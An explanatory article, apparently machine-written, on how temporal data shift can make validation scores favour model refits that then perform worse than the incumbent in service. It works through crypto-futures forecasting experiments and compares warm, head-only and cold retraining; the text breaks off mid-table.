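# Why held-out validation can favour unsafe model replacements when data change over time

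## What validation measures and what a replacement decision needs to know

When a machine-learning model is in regular use, its operators often collect newer data, train a new version, and decide whether it should replace the old one. They usually base this decision on validation scores. They set some examples aside before training, score both models on them afterwards, and install the one that does better. This works as long as the data arriving after the switch resemble the held-out examples. If the data change over time, the new model can score higher on those examples and then do worse in use than the old one would have done.

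### One timeline, two models

An algorithm fits a model's parameters to the training data. Developers keep some of the data they already have out of training as a held-out validation set, which they use to decide when to stop training or which of several models to keep. Both sets come from before the model's release. Forward data arrive only after the developers have trained and chosen the model. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (Cai and Ye, 2025) uses the same division. Fitting and validation use only data from before a training date, and the model then has to predict what comes after it. Developers may sample the validation set at random from the past data or use the most recent stretch, and the choice matters a good deal, but neither kind of set includes data from after the release.

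The European Union's AI Act defines training, validation and testing data in its list of terms, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Training data serve to fit the parameters, validation data to evaluate the trained system and tune how it learns, and testing data to check the system independently before it goes on the market. All three exist before release, so a developer can follow the definitions exactly and still have no forward data.

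Forward data also take time to become useful, because the true outcomes arrive after the inputs. The wait between a prediction and its outcome, called the label delay, may be five minutes for a price and years for a mortgage.

The *incumbent* is the model currently in use, including any updates made since its release. The *challenger* is the newly trained model that might replace it, and *promotion* means installing the challenger in the incumbent's place. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), who study systems that monitor network traffic for attacks, define the value of a promotion in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*. It is a weighted average, over the next several batches of traffic, of the challenger's accuracy minus the incumbent's. Promotion is worthwhile if this average is positive, but it can't be calculated on the day of the decision because none of those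 batches has arrived yet.

Retraining often starts because a statistical monitor has detected that recent traffic looks different from older traffic. This is evidence that the data have changed, but as Fernández-Barrios and colleagues point out, it does not show that the challenger copes with the change better than the incumbent.

### Log loss

Many models give probabilities instead of a single answer, and log loss is a standard way to score those probabilities. For each case, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened, and the model's score is the average over all cases. Lower is better. A model that was certain and right every time would score 0. There is no upper limit, and a single case in which the model gave the true outcome a probability of 1% has a loss of about 4.6.

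Suppose a model forecasts whether a price will fall, stay about level or rise, and is scored by log loss, where lower is better. Giving each outcome a probability of one third yields a loss of ln 3, about 1.099, whatever happens. A model that always gives 50% to a fall, 30% to level and 20% to a rise has a loss of 0.693 when the price falls, 1.204 when it stays level and 1.609 when it rises. If the outcomes occur in those proportions, its average loss is 1.030, which is better than guessing uniformly. If the market then changes so that all three outcomes are equally common, its average loss rises to 1.169, worse than uniform guessing, even though its forecasts have not changed.

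Real differences are often much smaller than that. *Train Often, Deploy Selectively* (Dutta, 2026) studies crypto-market forecasts in which the three classes come up about equally often and a good model scores near 1.07. That score corresponds to an average probability (a geometric mean) of 34.3% on the true outcome, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The difference between a useful model and a useless one is so small that the second and third decimal places of the score matter.

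### Three ways the data can change

*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) follows the usual division of temporal distribution shift by what changes: the inputs, the frequencies of the labels (the outcomes the model predicts), or the relation between input and label.

In 2020, face masks changed the inputs to face-recognition systems. Photographs showed much less of each face, although people's faces and identities stayed the same. NIST, the US standards institute, tested 89 commercial face-recognition algorithms on pictures with masks drawn in digitally, and even the best had error rates between 5% and 50%.

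Influenza season changes how often each label occurs. Pneumonia is the standard example, used in both *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) and *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023). Pneumonia makes people cough in July much as it does in January, but during an outbreak far more of the people who cough have pneumonia. A model fitted in summer will therefore underestimate the probability of pneumonia in winter, even though it learned the symptoms correctly.

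The relation between a symptom and a disease can itself change, as it did for loss of smell and COVID-19 when the virus changed. Callejon-Leblic, Moreno-Luna and colleagues (2021) applied machine learning to this symptom early in the pandemic in *Loss of Smell and Taste Can Accurately Predict COVID-19 Infection*. A later British study based on a symptom-reporting app, *Symptom prevalence, duration, and risk of hospital admission*, compared 4,990 vaccinated patients from the months of the delta variant with 4,990 matched patients from the first weeks of omicron. The share who lost their sense of smell fell from 52.7% to 16.7%, according to *A Comprehensive Review of COVID-19-Related Olfactory Deficiency*. A rule based on loss of smell would therefore have identified about half of the delta patients and one in six of the omicron patients.

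Holzinger and Colletti note that these kinds of shift rarely occur alone. In the pneumonia case, the disease has become more common, so a patient with a cough is also more likely to have it. Cai and Ye observe that shift can also occur within the training data, before a model is released. In their example of house prices, housing policy and public sentiment change while the sales records accumulate.

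### The gap identity

Write $V_I$ and $V_C$ for the validation losses of the incumbent and the challenger, and $F_I$ and $F_C$ for their losses on the same forward data. A model's validation-to-forward gap is its forward loss minus its validation loss, so that $G_I = F_I - V_I$ and $G_C = F_C - V_C$. The decision turns on $F_I - F_C$, the amount by which the challenger will beat the incumbent on forward data. Replace each forward loss by validation loss plus gap, and rearrange:

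$$F_I - F_C = (V_I + G_I) - (V_C + G_C) = (V_I - V_C) - (G_C - G_I)$$

In words, the challenger's forward advantage is its validation advantage minus the difference between its gap and the incumbent's gap. Here is an invented case with realistic numbers:

| | Validation loss | Forward loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 1.070 | 1.075 | 0.005 |
| Challenger | 1.050 | 1.110 | 0.060 |
| Challenger's advantage | 0.020 | −0.035 | |

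The challenger's validation loss is 0.020 lower than the incumbent's, but the gap between its validation and forward losses is 0.055 larger, so its forward loss is 0.035 higher. The challenger's forward loss also exceeds 1.099, the loss from uniform guessing, which the validation results don't show.

The identity holds for any two models evaluated on the same validation set and the same forward data, but it does not explain why gaps arise. Validation gives $V_I - V_C$. It does not give the difference in gaps, which depends on forward losses that are not yet available. The ranking flips exactly when that difference exceeds the validation lead.

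Some causes of unequal gaps are unrelated to time. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) split the difference between an old and a new test score into three parts: inflation from tuning a model on the data used to score it, a real change in the data, and chance in which cases were sampled. Temporal shift is the change in the data. The inflation is likely to differ between models, because the challenger's developers have usually just used the validation set to decide when to stop training, while the incumbent had no such help unless its updates drew on the same data. The challenger may well therefore have a larger gap before anything in the world has changed.

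### Shared gaps and unequal gaps

If both models have the same gap, the validation lead carries over intact, however large the gap is. Recht and colleagues found something close to this when they rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They repeated the original procedure on new images from a similar period, so they were not measuring change over time. Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points across a wide range of models, but the models' ranking hardly changed. ResNet-152 led the much older AlexNet by 21.8 points on the old images and by 23.0 on the new ones. Someone choosing between those two on the old test set would have picked the better model but greatly overestimated its accuracy on the new images.

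Rankings held up less well among models with similar scores. The top model on the old images scored 82.9%, and another near the top scored 82.5%. On the new images both scored 72.2%, and the old leader ranked third. Even a small difference in how much two models decline can matter when the lead between them is small. Holzinger and Colletti found another nearly uniform decline when they trained models to sort scientific abstracts by subject and tested them on later years. Every family of models that they trained for the task lost between 2.7 and 3.4 points. But the families had started within about a point of one another, so the spread in their losses was nearly as large as the initial differences between them.

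In their work on Amazon reviews, one model beat another on held-out reviews but did worse on later ones. The models predicted a review's star rating from its text and were scored by squared error averaged equally over the five ratings, so lower is again better. One model, a recurrent network, read the review word by word. Another averaged the representations of all the words and ignored their order. With training data from the first half of 2014, the recurrent network had an error of 0.790 on held-out reviews from the same months, against 0.836 for the averaging model. On the later reviews, which ran to 2023, their errors averaged 1.073 and 0.972 respectively. The recurrent network's lead of 0.046 became a deficit of 0.101 because its error rose by 0.283, while the averaging model's rose by 0.136.

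Holzinger and Colletti think the recurrent network had fitted the way people phrased reviews in the training period, which changes over time. That is plausible, but they did not isolate the cause. The reversal also disappeared when the training data ran to the first half of 2017, with the recurrent network leading by 0.080 on held-out reviews and still by 0.045 on later ones. The 2014 figures come from a single half-year of training data and a very long period of later reviews. They show that a reversal of this size can happen between two ordinary models on real text, but not how often it happens.

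A large gap is also poor evidence that a model has gone wrong, since later data may be harder. In *Tracking Adaptation Time*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle studied a model that classifies American school portraits by gender. Around 1970, its accuracy was about 99% on portraits from its own period and 77% on later ones, but it still reached about 90% of the accuracy of models trained on those later years. Harder data tend to raise the losses of both the incumbent and the challenger, and the shared increase cancels in the identity.

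### The incumbent as it stands at release

All of this assumes that $F_I$ belongs to the right incumbent. Offline experiments usually start from a saved model, or checkpoint, and compare every later refit with it because that is convenient. But the checkpoint may no longer be in service when the release decision is made. Dutta describes how a serving model can keep changing between scheduled rebuilds by refreshing the statistics it uses to scale its inputs, taking in true outcomes as they arrive, and adjusting its final prediction layer.

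Suppose that on next week's data the old checkpoint would have a loss of 1.090, the maintained incumbent 1.075 and the challenger 1.080. The challenger beats the checkpoint by 0.010, but installing it would make the service worse by 0.005, because it would replace the maintained incumbent, not the checkpoint. The formula from Fernández-Barrios and colleagues uses the incumbent as it stood when someone proposed the challenger, which suits a classifier that stays fixed between replacements. If the incumbent would have kept learning during the forward period, its forward loss has to include that learning, or the comparison will usually favour the challenger too much.

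Dutta adds that the winning model becomes the starting point for the next refit, so the effects of a bad promotion can last beyond the week in which it happened.

Teams can test a new model against an incumbent that is still being updated, and the new model sometimes wins. *Knowledge-Geometry Decoupling* (2026) reports a live test at Shopee, an online marketplace, against a production ranking model that had been continually updated for more than six months. The new model had a month and a half of offline training and then received the same daily data as the production model. Over two weeks, with more than ten million users in each group, it raised the value of sales per user by 1.75%. A win over a six-month-old copy of the production model would have been much weaker evidence for replacing it.

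### What "unsafe" means

Dutta uses the phrase "unsafe replacements" for refits that looked good on validation data but would have made the forecasts worse in service. More generally, a replacement is unsafe if the served system then does worse than the incumbent would have done, in either prediction loss or behaviour. The definition includes behaviour because a language model can answer test questions as well as its predecessor and still behave differently towards users.

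"Unsafe" here describes the challenger relative to the incumbent, so even an excellent model is an unsafe replacement for a better one. The word does not imply malice, and it need not mean physical danger, although a worse detector of attacks or disease may create that too. If losses jump in the month after a promotion, the replacement was unsafe only if the incumbent would have had lower losses in the same month. An operator who switched the incumbent off on release day and kept no copy running cannot find this out directly.

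## Crypto futures: refits that failed on the following weeks

In a stress test from Dutta's study of crypto-market forecasts, refitted models did far worse than both the model they replaced and guessing. Dutta replayed historical data for the test and deliberately chose a difficult network.

### The forecasting task

The forecasts concern perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a cryptocurrency and have no expiry date. The data, from the crypto exchange Binance, cover eight currencies, including Bitcoin and Dogecoin, each in two types of contract. The model's inputs describe the order book, the exchange's list of open offers to buy and sell. *LOB-Based Deep Learning Models for Stock Price Trend Prediction* (2023) defines the usual record of an order book as a price and a volume at each of several levels on both sides. Dutta instead groups the offers into ten bands and describes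 them with 40 numbers, such as the logarithm of the quantity in a band and the band's share of all offers on its side.

A new record arrives every 30 seconds. The model takes the latest 60 records, which cover half an hour of trading, and gives probabilities that the price will be down, neutral or up 300 seconds later. Neutral means within 0.05%, so a Bitcoin price of $100,000 has to move by more than $50 to count as up or down. In the 22 weeks from August 2025 to early January 2026, 34.75% of the outcomes were down, 30.88% neutral and 34.37% up. A model that always forecast those shares would have had a log loss of 1.097, barely better than the 1.099 from giving each outcome an equal probability.

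Other work on these markets also finds only a weak signal. *The Quarter-Hour Effect* (2026), which covers six crypto-futures contracts, reports that returns at the opening of each quarter-hour are predictable with an AUC of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### How the incumbent keeps up

The incumbent puts its inputs on a common scale by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running measure of spread. It updates both at a rate of 1% after each forecast. With one update per record, an old record's influence on them halves about every 35 minutes.

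The true outcomes arrive 300 seconds late. Plain gradient descent then uses them to adjust the model's head, the final layer, which turns the network's features into three probabilities. Each update moves the head's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, with a learning rate of 0.0003. The earlier layers, which compute the features, stay fixed until someone refits the whole network.

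### The 28-day refit

Each refit starts from a complete copy of the incumbent and uses the preceding 28 days of data, 21 for training and seven for validation. Dutta trains the copy with Adam, a form of gradient descent that sets the step size for each weight from that weight's recent gradients. He starts Adam afresh for every refit, with a learning rate of 0.001. Training lasts at most 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and stops early if log loss on the validation week fails to improve for three epochs.

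For one contract, 21 days contain at most 60,480 records. Training on that many for 50 epochs in batches of 128 would take more than 23,000 weight updates. That many updates can fit a lot of noise when the signal is this weak, and the validation week is the main protection against it. The week's roughly 20,000 examples provide less evidence than independent ones would, because consecutive inputs share 59 of their 60 records.

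Early stopping has a drawback even in a stable market. Log loss combines calibration error, which is general over- or underconfidence, with refinement error, which is a failure to tell the classes apart. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, found that the two errors reach their minimums at different times during training, so the epoch with the lowest validation loss is a compromise that minimizes neither error.

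### Changing the scale without changing the forecasts

Each refit also computes a new mean and spread for every input from recent history. A new scale on its own would alter every forecast, because the weights belong to the old scale. Dutta therefore adjusts the layer that receives the scaled inputs. If the means change from $\mu$ to $\mu'$ and the spreads from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$, the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ become

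$$W' = W\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma'/\sigma), \qquad b' = b + W\left(\frac{\mu'-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Suppose a model has one input, with a mean of 10 and a spread of 2, and uses a weight of 0.6 and an offset of 0.1. An input of 13 is scaled to (13 − 10)/2 = 1.5, and the output is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.1 = 1.0. If the mean then rises to 12 and the spread to 4, the formula gives a new weight of 0.6 × 4/2 = 1.2 and a new offset of 0.1 + 0.6 × (12 − 10)/2 = 0.7. The same input is now scaled to (13 − 12)/4 = 0.25, and the output is still 1.2 × 0.25 + 0.7 = 1.0. With the old weight and offset, the output would have dropped to 0.25.

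Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, used the same method at the output end of a network. They rescaled the quantities to be predicted and corrected the last layer to match. The correction is exact for every input, but it doesn't control what happens once training starts. Lafond, Vasilache and Bottou (2017), in *Diagonal Rescaling For Neural Networks*, derived how a change of scale alters later weight updates even when the network's outputs stay the same. In the example, the gradient for the weight is proportional to the scaled input, which has fallen from 1.5 to 0.25. Under plain gradient descent, the same error on this input would now change the slope of the output against the original input by only a twelfth as much. Adam would reduce some of the difference, but training would still change the weights differently. So a warm refit,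 which retrains all the weights from the incumbent's, starts with the incumbent's forecasts but may end up far from them.

### The Temporal-CNN test

Dutta's main model is small. It reduces each record to 24 numbers, takes their mean, maximum and latest values over the half-hour, and passes these through one more layer before the head. For the stress test, Dutta kept the same refit recipe but used a temporal convolutional network, or Temporal-CNN. *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling* (2018) describes such networks as applying filters along a sequence without passing information from later steps to earlier ones, and spacing out the filters' inputs so that deep layers can use information from much earlier steps.

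Dutta ran three kinds of diagnostic fits: warm refits, head-only refits (which retrain just the final layer), and cold refits (which retrain everything from random weights). Dutta ran six configurations in all, each with six combinations of market and random seed. The validation-to-forward gaps were large for all three kinds. Dutta plots the medians and ranges of these gaps but does not print the values.

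The full replay then compared policies for installing warm refits. One never refitted and relied on the incumbent's continual updates. Another installed each refit as soon as training ended. A third ran each refit alongside the incumbent for a week and then installed it regardless of the results.

| Policy | Log loss | Average probability of the true outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing, for comparison | 1.0986 | 33.3% |
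| Maintained incumbent, no refits | 1.07117 | 34.3% |
| Every refit installed at once | 12.6506 | about 1 in 312,000 |
| Every refit installed after a week | 15.8667 | about 1 in 7.8 million |

The probabilities are geometric means, which a few terrible forecasts can greatly lower. A model that chose an outcome at random, and gave each of the others a probability of about six in a billion, would be right a third of the time and still have a log loss of 12.65. The figures do show extreme miscalibration. A forecaster who cannot tell the outcomes apart but gives well-calibrated probabilities has a loss of at most 1.099, so at least 11.5 of the 12.65 must be calibration error.

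The averages don't show how widely the damage spread. Dutta's scoring caps the loss on any single forecast at about 691. If fewer than 2% of forecasts had reached that cap and the rest had been as good as the incumbent's, the average would still have been about 12.65. That is an extreme case, but complete failure on a few contracts would need a different fix from moderate failure on all of them.

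One gate promoted a refit only after it had beaten the incumbent on a week of forward data. It rejected 236 of the 240 refits and kept the loss at 1.07141.

### How one refit damages the next

Dutta attributes the scale of the losses to repeated replacement, which amplified the mismatch between the recipe and the network. The 22-week replay of the main model also had 240 proposed refits, five for each of 48 combinations of currency, contract type and seed. If the stress test followed the same schedule, no model was replaced more than five times.

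On a scheduled date, the system copies the serving model, refits the copy and replaces the serving model with it, either at once or a week later. Incoming outcomes then adjust only the new model's head, so any damage to its earlier layers remains. The next refit starts from a copy of this model and inherits that damage. Early stopping can choose the best epoch from that starting point, but it cannot bring back the healthy model from two refits earlier.

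Recommender systems that train continually can also reach a state that more training does not fix. Tang, Sathiamoorthy and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems*, studied a YouTube model whose loss sometimes rose sharply and never returned to its earlier level. They attribute this to training steps that are too large where the loss surface is steep, and they think sudden changes in the data can make it steeper. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Training Instability in Large-Scale Recommender Systems*, describe a similar sequence in a short-video recommender, in which the data shift, the gradients become very large, the weights grow, and the outputs and losses become extreme. They could not confirm that order for every failure from their aggregated measurements.

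The parallel with Dutta's refits is loose. An explosion during the refit would probably have raised the validation loss too, but these refits got much worse after validation. If one occurred, it was more likely during the updates to the head in service. In the simple quadratic case that Tang and colleagues use, gradient descent is stable only if the learning rate is below two divided by the largest curvature. If the refitted layers passed much larger values to the head, the curvature there would rise while the learning rate stayed at 0.0003. Dutta did not test this.

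Repeated training can also reduce a network's ability to learn. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, found that standard networks that keep learning from new data eventually learn no better than a shallow network. But *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that the problem is less serious when the data change gradually, and five refits is not many. A network that had merely stopped learning would also be unlikely to reach a loss of 12, because a loss that high requires confidently wrong predictions.

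The cold refits inherited no weights from earlier models and still had large gaps, so compounding isn't needed to explain the gaps. How much it added to the final losses is unclear, because Dutta does not report the loss after each refit. The gated run could help settle this. It rejected almost every challenger, so nearly all of its refits started from a healthy incumbent, and their individual forward losses would show how bad a single refit was without compounding. The paper does not report those losses either. It also does not explain why delayed installation did worse than immediate installation, even though the delay meant each refit entered service a week later.

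### What the three kinds of refit rule out

The diagnostic fits narrow down the cause. Both the cold refits and the head-only refits had large gaps, so the failure does not require inherited weights or retraining of the earlier layers, respectively. A harder market cannot explain losses above 12, because the maintained incumbent, also a Temporal-CNN, averaged 1.071 over the same period.

The main remaining explanations for the failures are the training recipe and the type of network, which the refits shared. Dutta calls the combination "severely misspecified", which is probably right. But Dutta did not change one ingredient at a time, so the learning rate, the short history, the stopping rule and the input scaling are all still possible causes.

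The scaling could cause problems because a refit computes its means and spreads from weeks of history, while the model in service soon relies on averages dominated by the last few hours. The correction formula applies when the refit begins, but Dutta describes no such correction for the small refreshes during service, so those refreshes can change the forecasts. *NOTE* (2022), a paper on networks that adapt while in use, argues that statistics from a run of similar, consecutive inputs can remove information the network needs. Still, the incumbent went through the same refreshes and performed well, so they can't be the whole explanation.

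### Whether validation favoured the refits

Dutta writes that the gate protected the service even though "conventional validation repeatedly favors unsafe replacements". The printed results support only part of this. A large gap between a refit's validation loss and its forward loss does not show that the refit beat the incumbent on validation data, and Dutta does not print the two models' scores on the same validation week. A refit with a validation loss of 3 and a forward loss of 13 would have a large gap, but nobody comparing it with an incumbent whose loss was near 1.07 would have installed it.

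The claim is plausible for warm refits. They start with the incumbent's forecasts, and early stopping selects for lower validation loss, so many of them probably did beat the incumbent on that week. The comparison would even have been biased towards the incumbent if Dutta had scored its latest version, whose head had already learned from the week's outcomes. The claim is less plausible for cold refits because they don't start with the incumbent's forecasts.

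The two automatic policies installed every refit without a validation comparison, so their losses of 12.65 and 15.87 are the result of unchecked replacement. A direct test of the claim would install a refit only if it beat the incumbent on the validation week. Dutta did not run that policy, so it is unclear whether it would have prevented most of the losses or very little of them.

Failures this large would also be easy to catch in live use. Outcomes arrive after five minutes, so an operator watching the log loss could have withdrawn a model with a loss of 12 within the hour. By contrast, a refit that raised the loss from 1.071 to 1.080 could go unnoticed for weeks.

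## Warm, head-only and cold refits: what each changes and how each can mislead

Dutta's diagnostic fits were head-only, warm and cold refits, which differ in how much of the incumbent they keep. All three got much worse after validation. An even smaller change keeps the whole network and only corrects its output probabilities. Any of the four can do well on last month's data and badly on next month's, for somewhat different reasons.

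### Recalibrating the outputs

Recalibration leaves the model's parameters unchanged. An operator uses recent cases with known outcomes to fit a function that turns each of the model's probabilities into a new one. In isotonic regression, a common method, the function can have any shape as long as it never decreases. If the incumbent rated one borrower riskier than another, the recalibrated model may rate them equal but can't reverse their order.

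The model keeps what it learned about who is riskier than whom and takes the overall level of risk from recent data. Suppose a lender's model gives a group of borrowers a 10% chance of default, and 20% of them default this year. Raising the forecast to 20% lowers the group's log loss on this year's loans from 0.545 to 0.500. But if 12% default next year, the new forecast does worse than the old one would have, with a loss of 0.390 instead of 0.369.

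This year's score is even less informative if the operator used the same loans to fit the function. Isotonic regression pools neighbouring scores into groups and forecasts each group's observed default rate, so its forecasts match those loans exactly at the group level, even when a group is small and its rate is partly due to chance.

### Head-only refits

In a head-only refit, the operator runs the new examples through the incumbent's earlier layers, records the resulting features, and trains a new final layer on them. With a linear head this is logistic regression, so it is fast.

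Head-only refitting can work well because networks often learn useful features but give them too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on composite pictures of waterbirds and landbirds, which the network had to tell apart. In 95% of the training pictures, the background matched the bird. An ordinary network relied heavily on the background. Its accuracy was 98.1% on the usual mix of pictures but 74.9% on the worst combination of bird and background. The researchers then trained a new head on a small held-out set in which all four combinations were equally common. Accuracy on the worst combination rose to 92.9%, while accuracy on the usual mix fell to 94.2%.

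The old head therefore scores 3.9 points higher on a validation set with the usual mix, although it does far worse where the background is misleading. The same thing can happen with a head-only refit on recent data. If a cue happens to predict the outcome during the refit period, the new head will give it a large weight. That weight will also help it on validation data from the same period, but performance will drop when the cue stops predicting the outcome.

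A new head also can't use information that the earlier layers have discarded. If two inputs produce the same features, every possible head gives them the same answer. *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (2026) states this in general form and adds that features that retain the needed information can transfer successfully. Kirichenko and colleagues found this limit using pictures with a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. A new head could not reliably recover the difference between cars and trucks when the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, but it could when the digit was right 99% of the time. The few contrary examples in the original training data were enough for the network to learn the harder feature.

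Results on medical data are less encouraging. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that retraining the head could improve performance on the worst group, but the model remained susceptible to misleading cues.

### Warm refits

A warm refit copies the incumbent and continues training all of its weights. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) showed that this can lower held-out accuracy even when the data don't change over time. Ash and Adams trained an image network on a random half of the training pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then continued on the full set. They trained another network on the full set from random weights. Both fitted the training pictures equally well, but with the Adam optimizer, the warm-started network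 scored 74.4% on held-out pictures and the fresh one 78.0%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the scores were 35.0% and 41.4%. There was almost no difference for this network on pictures of house numbers, an easier task. Logistic regression lost little accuracy from warm-starting on any of the three collections.

In the second round of training, the new pictures produced much larger gradients than the old ones. Ash and Adams fixed this imbalance by multiplying every weight by a number below 1 and adding a little random noise before retraining. Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident, so the old pictures produce sizeable gradients again, but it mostly leaves the predicted class unchanged. When they added 1,000 new pictures at a time and shrank the weights to 60% of their values before each round, the network was as accurate as one trained from scratch and took much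 less time to train.

Held-out data from the same source reveal this kind of damage if the team also trains a cold refit for comparison. A warm refit trained on twice as much data may well beat the incumbent and still be worse than a cold refit.

People often call this loss of plasticity, a term that covers two problems. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* separates a network's ability to train from its ability to generalize. Losing the ability to train is easy to notice because the network can't fit new data, but a network that has lost the ability to generalize may still fit the refit data perfectly.

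### How a warm refit can distort good features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, studied what happens when the data do change. They took networks already trained on large image collections, attached a new head, and trained either the whole network or only the head. On held-out data like the training data, training the whole network gave an average accuracy of 85.1%, against 82.9% for the head alone. On ten datasets that differed from the training data, training only the head did better, averaging 66.2% against 59.3% for the whole network.

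On satellite pictures, the ranking of full and head-only training clearly reversed when the region changed. The networks learned from North American pictures to identify what a picture showed, such as a hospital. Full training was more accurate than head-only training on held-out North American pictures (56.5% against 49.1%) but less accurate on pictures from Africa and Europe (32.0% against 36.6%).

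A small linear model shows how this can happen. The earlier layer combines two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, into a single feature, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, and the head multiplies that feature by $v$. The true output is $x_1 + x_2$. The earlier layer already has the correct weights, $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, but the new head starts at $v = 0$. In every training example, $x_2$ is zero.

Head-only training raises $v$ to 1, and the model is then right everywhere. Full training changes $v$ and $b_1$ together. It leaves $b_2$ at 1, because an input that is always zero produces no gradient. At each step $v$ moves in proportion to $b_1$, and $b_1$ in proportion to $v$, so for very small steps $v^2 - b_1^2$ stays at its starting value of −1. Training stops when $vb_1 = 1$, at $v \approx 0.786$ and $b_1 \approx 1.272$. The finished model is

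$$\hat{y} = v(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2) \approx 1.000\,x_1 + 0.786\,x_2$$

Both models predict perfectly on validation data in which $x_2$ is still zero. Once $x_2$ varies, the fully trained model underestimates its effect. In practice the inherited features are never perfect, so full training can also fit the training data better than head-only training. When it does, the fully trained model scores better on validation but worse on later data.

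Early stopping doesn't fix this. Even when Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point and learning rate by accuracy on the changed data, which a real team wouldn't have, full training reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for head-only training. Training the head first and then the whole model worked much better, averaging 85.7% on familiar data and 68.9% on changed data. The features change less when full training starts from a good head.

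These results may not apply directly to a deployed model. Full training did better than head-only training when the new data closely resembled the old, and next month's data may well resemble last month's. A warm refit also starts with the incumbent's trained head instead of a random one, so it should distort the features less.

Suppose the incumbent in the example has $v = b_1 = b_2 = 1$ and the truth changes to $1.5x_1 + 1.5x_2$, while the refit data again contain only $x_1$. A warm refit ends with $v = b_1 \approx 1.225$, so its coefficient on $x_2$ is 1.225 instead of 1.5. A head-only refit gets both coefficients right. But if only the effect of $x_1$ had changed, the correct coefficient on $x_2$ would still be 1, and the warm refit would be closer. If $x_2$ never varies in the data, an operator can't tell which change happened.

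### Repairs, and why the results seem to disagree

Recent work has repaired much of the damage that warm starts can cause. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, focus on the size of each training step relative to the weights. Weights tend to grow during training, so the same step changes an old network less than a new one. Raising this relative step size again let networks replace old features and improved their accuracy after a warm start. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) also reduced the damage by making the learning rate rise and fall in cycles. This method worked less well when the early training data were defective for only some classes, and such defects are also harder to detect.

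*Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2025) instead pulls the size of each layer's weights back towards its starting value throughout training. In a repeat of the test of training on half the data and then all of it, this method did at least as well as the alternatives. Among the alternatives, penalties on the weights usually made small networks do better than fresh training but gave no advantage on a larger one, VGG-16. Resetting the head, or shrinking the weights and adding noise, helped VGG-16 but did little for the small networks. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) found that when a small language model was used to initialise a larger one, shrinking the inherited weights to between 20% and 40% of their size usually worked best.

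The most favourable results for continued training come from Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Twice as Fast*. Their network first learned 70 of the classes in CIFAR-100 and then trained on all 100. Continuing without other changes gave 65.3% accuracy, slightly below the 65.9% from a fresh start. They then shrank the old weights, penalized movement away from the initial random values, and sampled the easiest and hardest old pictures less often. The continued network reached 69.5%, compared with 68.3% for a fresh network given the same treatment. When they also decayed the learning rate faster, continued training could match fresh training with up to 2.7 times less computation.

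These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. In their main tests, Ash and Adams found that plain continuation did worse than fresh training, and so did Verwimp and colleagues. Repairs closed the gap in both cases. Ash and Adams also found that starting from a network trained on a different collection often helped when the new data were scarce, but that a fresh start frequently did better once they were plentiful. Verwimp and colleagues kept all the old data and did not count the computation used for the original training in their comparison.

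The success of a warm refit can depend on keeping the old data. Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, retrained compressed memories of patient records that a language model consults when it answers questions. These memories are small trained stores, not whole networks, but the choice between a warm and a fresh start is the same. Thirteen successive warm updates on new material alone were no better than never updating. Mixing in half of the older material kept accuracy within ten points of fresh retraining, the smallest difference the test could detect, with about half the compute.

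Dutta's warm refits used only the latest 28 days and did not shrink the weights, so the good results for continued training are weak evidence about how well those refits work. Most of these studies also test on held-out data from the same collections used for training. They show that a warm refit can match a cold one on such data, but not which would lose less performance over time.

### Cold refits and nine years of loans

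A cold refit keeps the incumbent's design, and usually its training recipe, but starts from random weights, which discards everything the incumbent learned. The new model is trained only on data from the refit window. If a condition was absent from that window, the new model can't learn it, and a validation set from the same months won't include it either.

In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) compare cold refits with recalibration on 1.35 million real loans issued from June 2007 to December 2018, about 20% of which ended in default. Their credit-risk model is a collection of decision trees, so it has no head to retrain. They trained it on loans from before 2010 and scored four policies on each year from 2010 to 2018.

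One policy never changed the model, and another recalibrated it every year on the previous year's loans. Rolling retraining fitted a new model every year to the previous three years of data. The selective policy measured how far the inputs had shifted from those of recent years. It did nothing after a small shift, recalibrated after a moderate one if the predicted probabilities had also become inaccurate, and retrained after a large one. Over the nine years, it retrained once and recalibrated twice.

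| Policy | AUC (higher is better) | Calibration error | Brier score | Year-to-year change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
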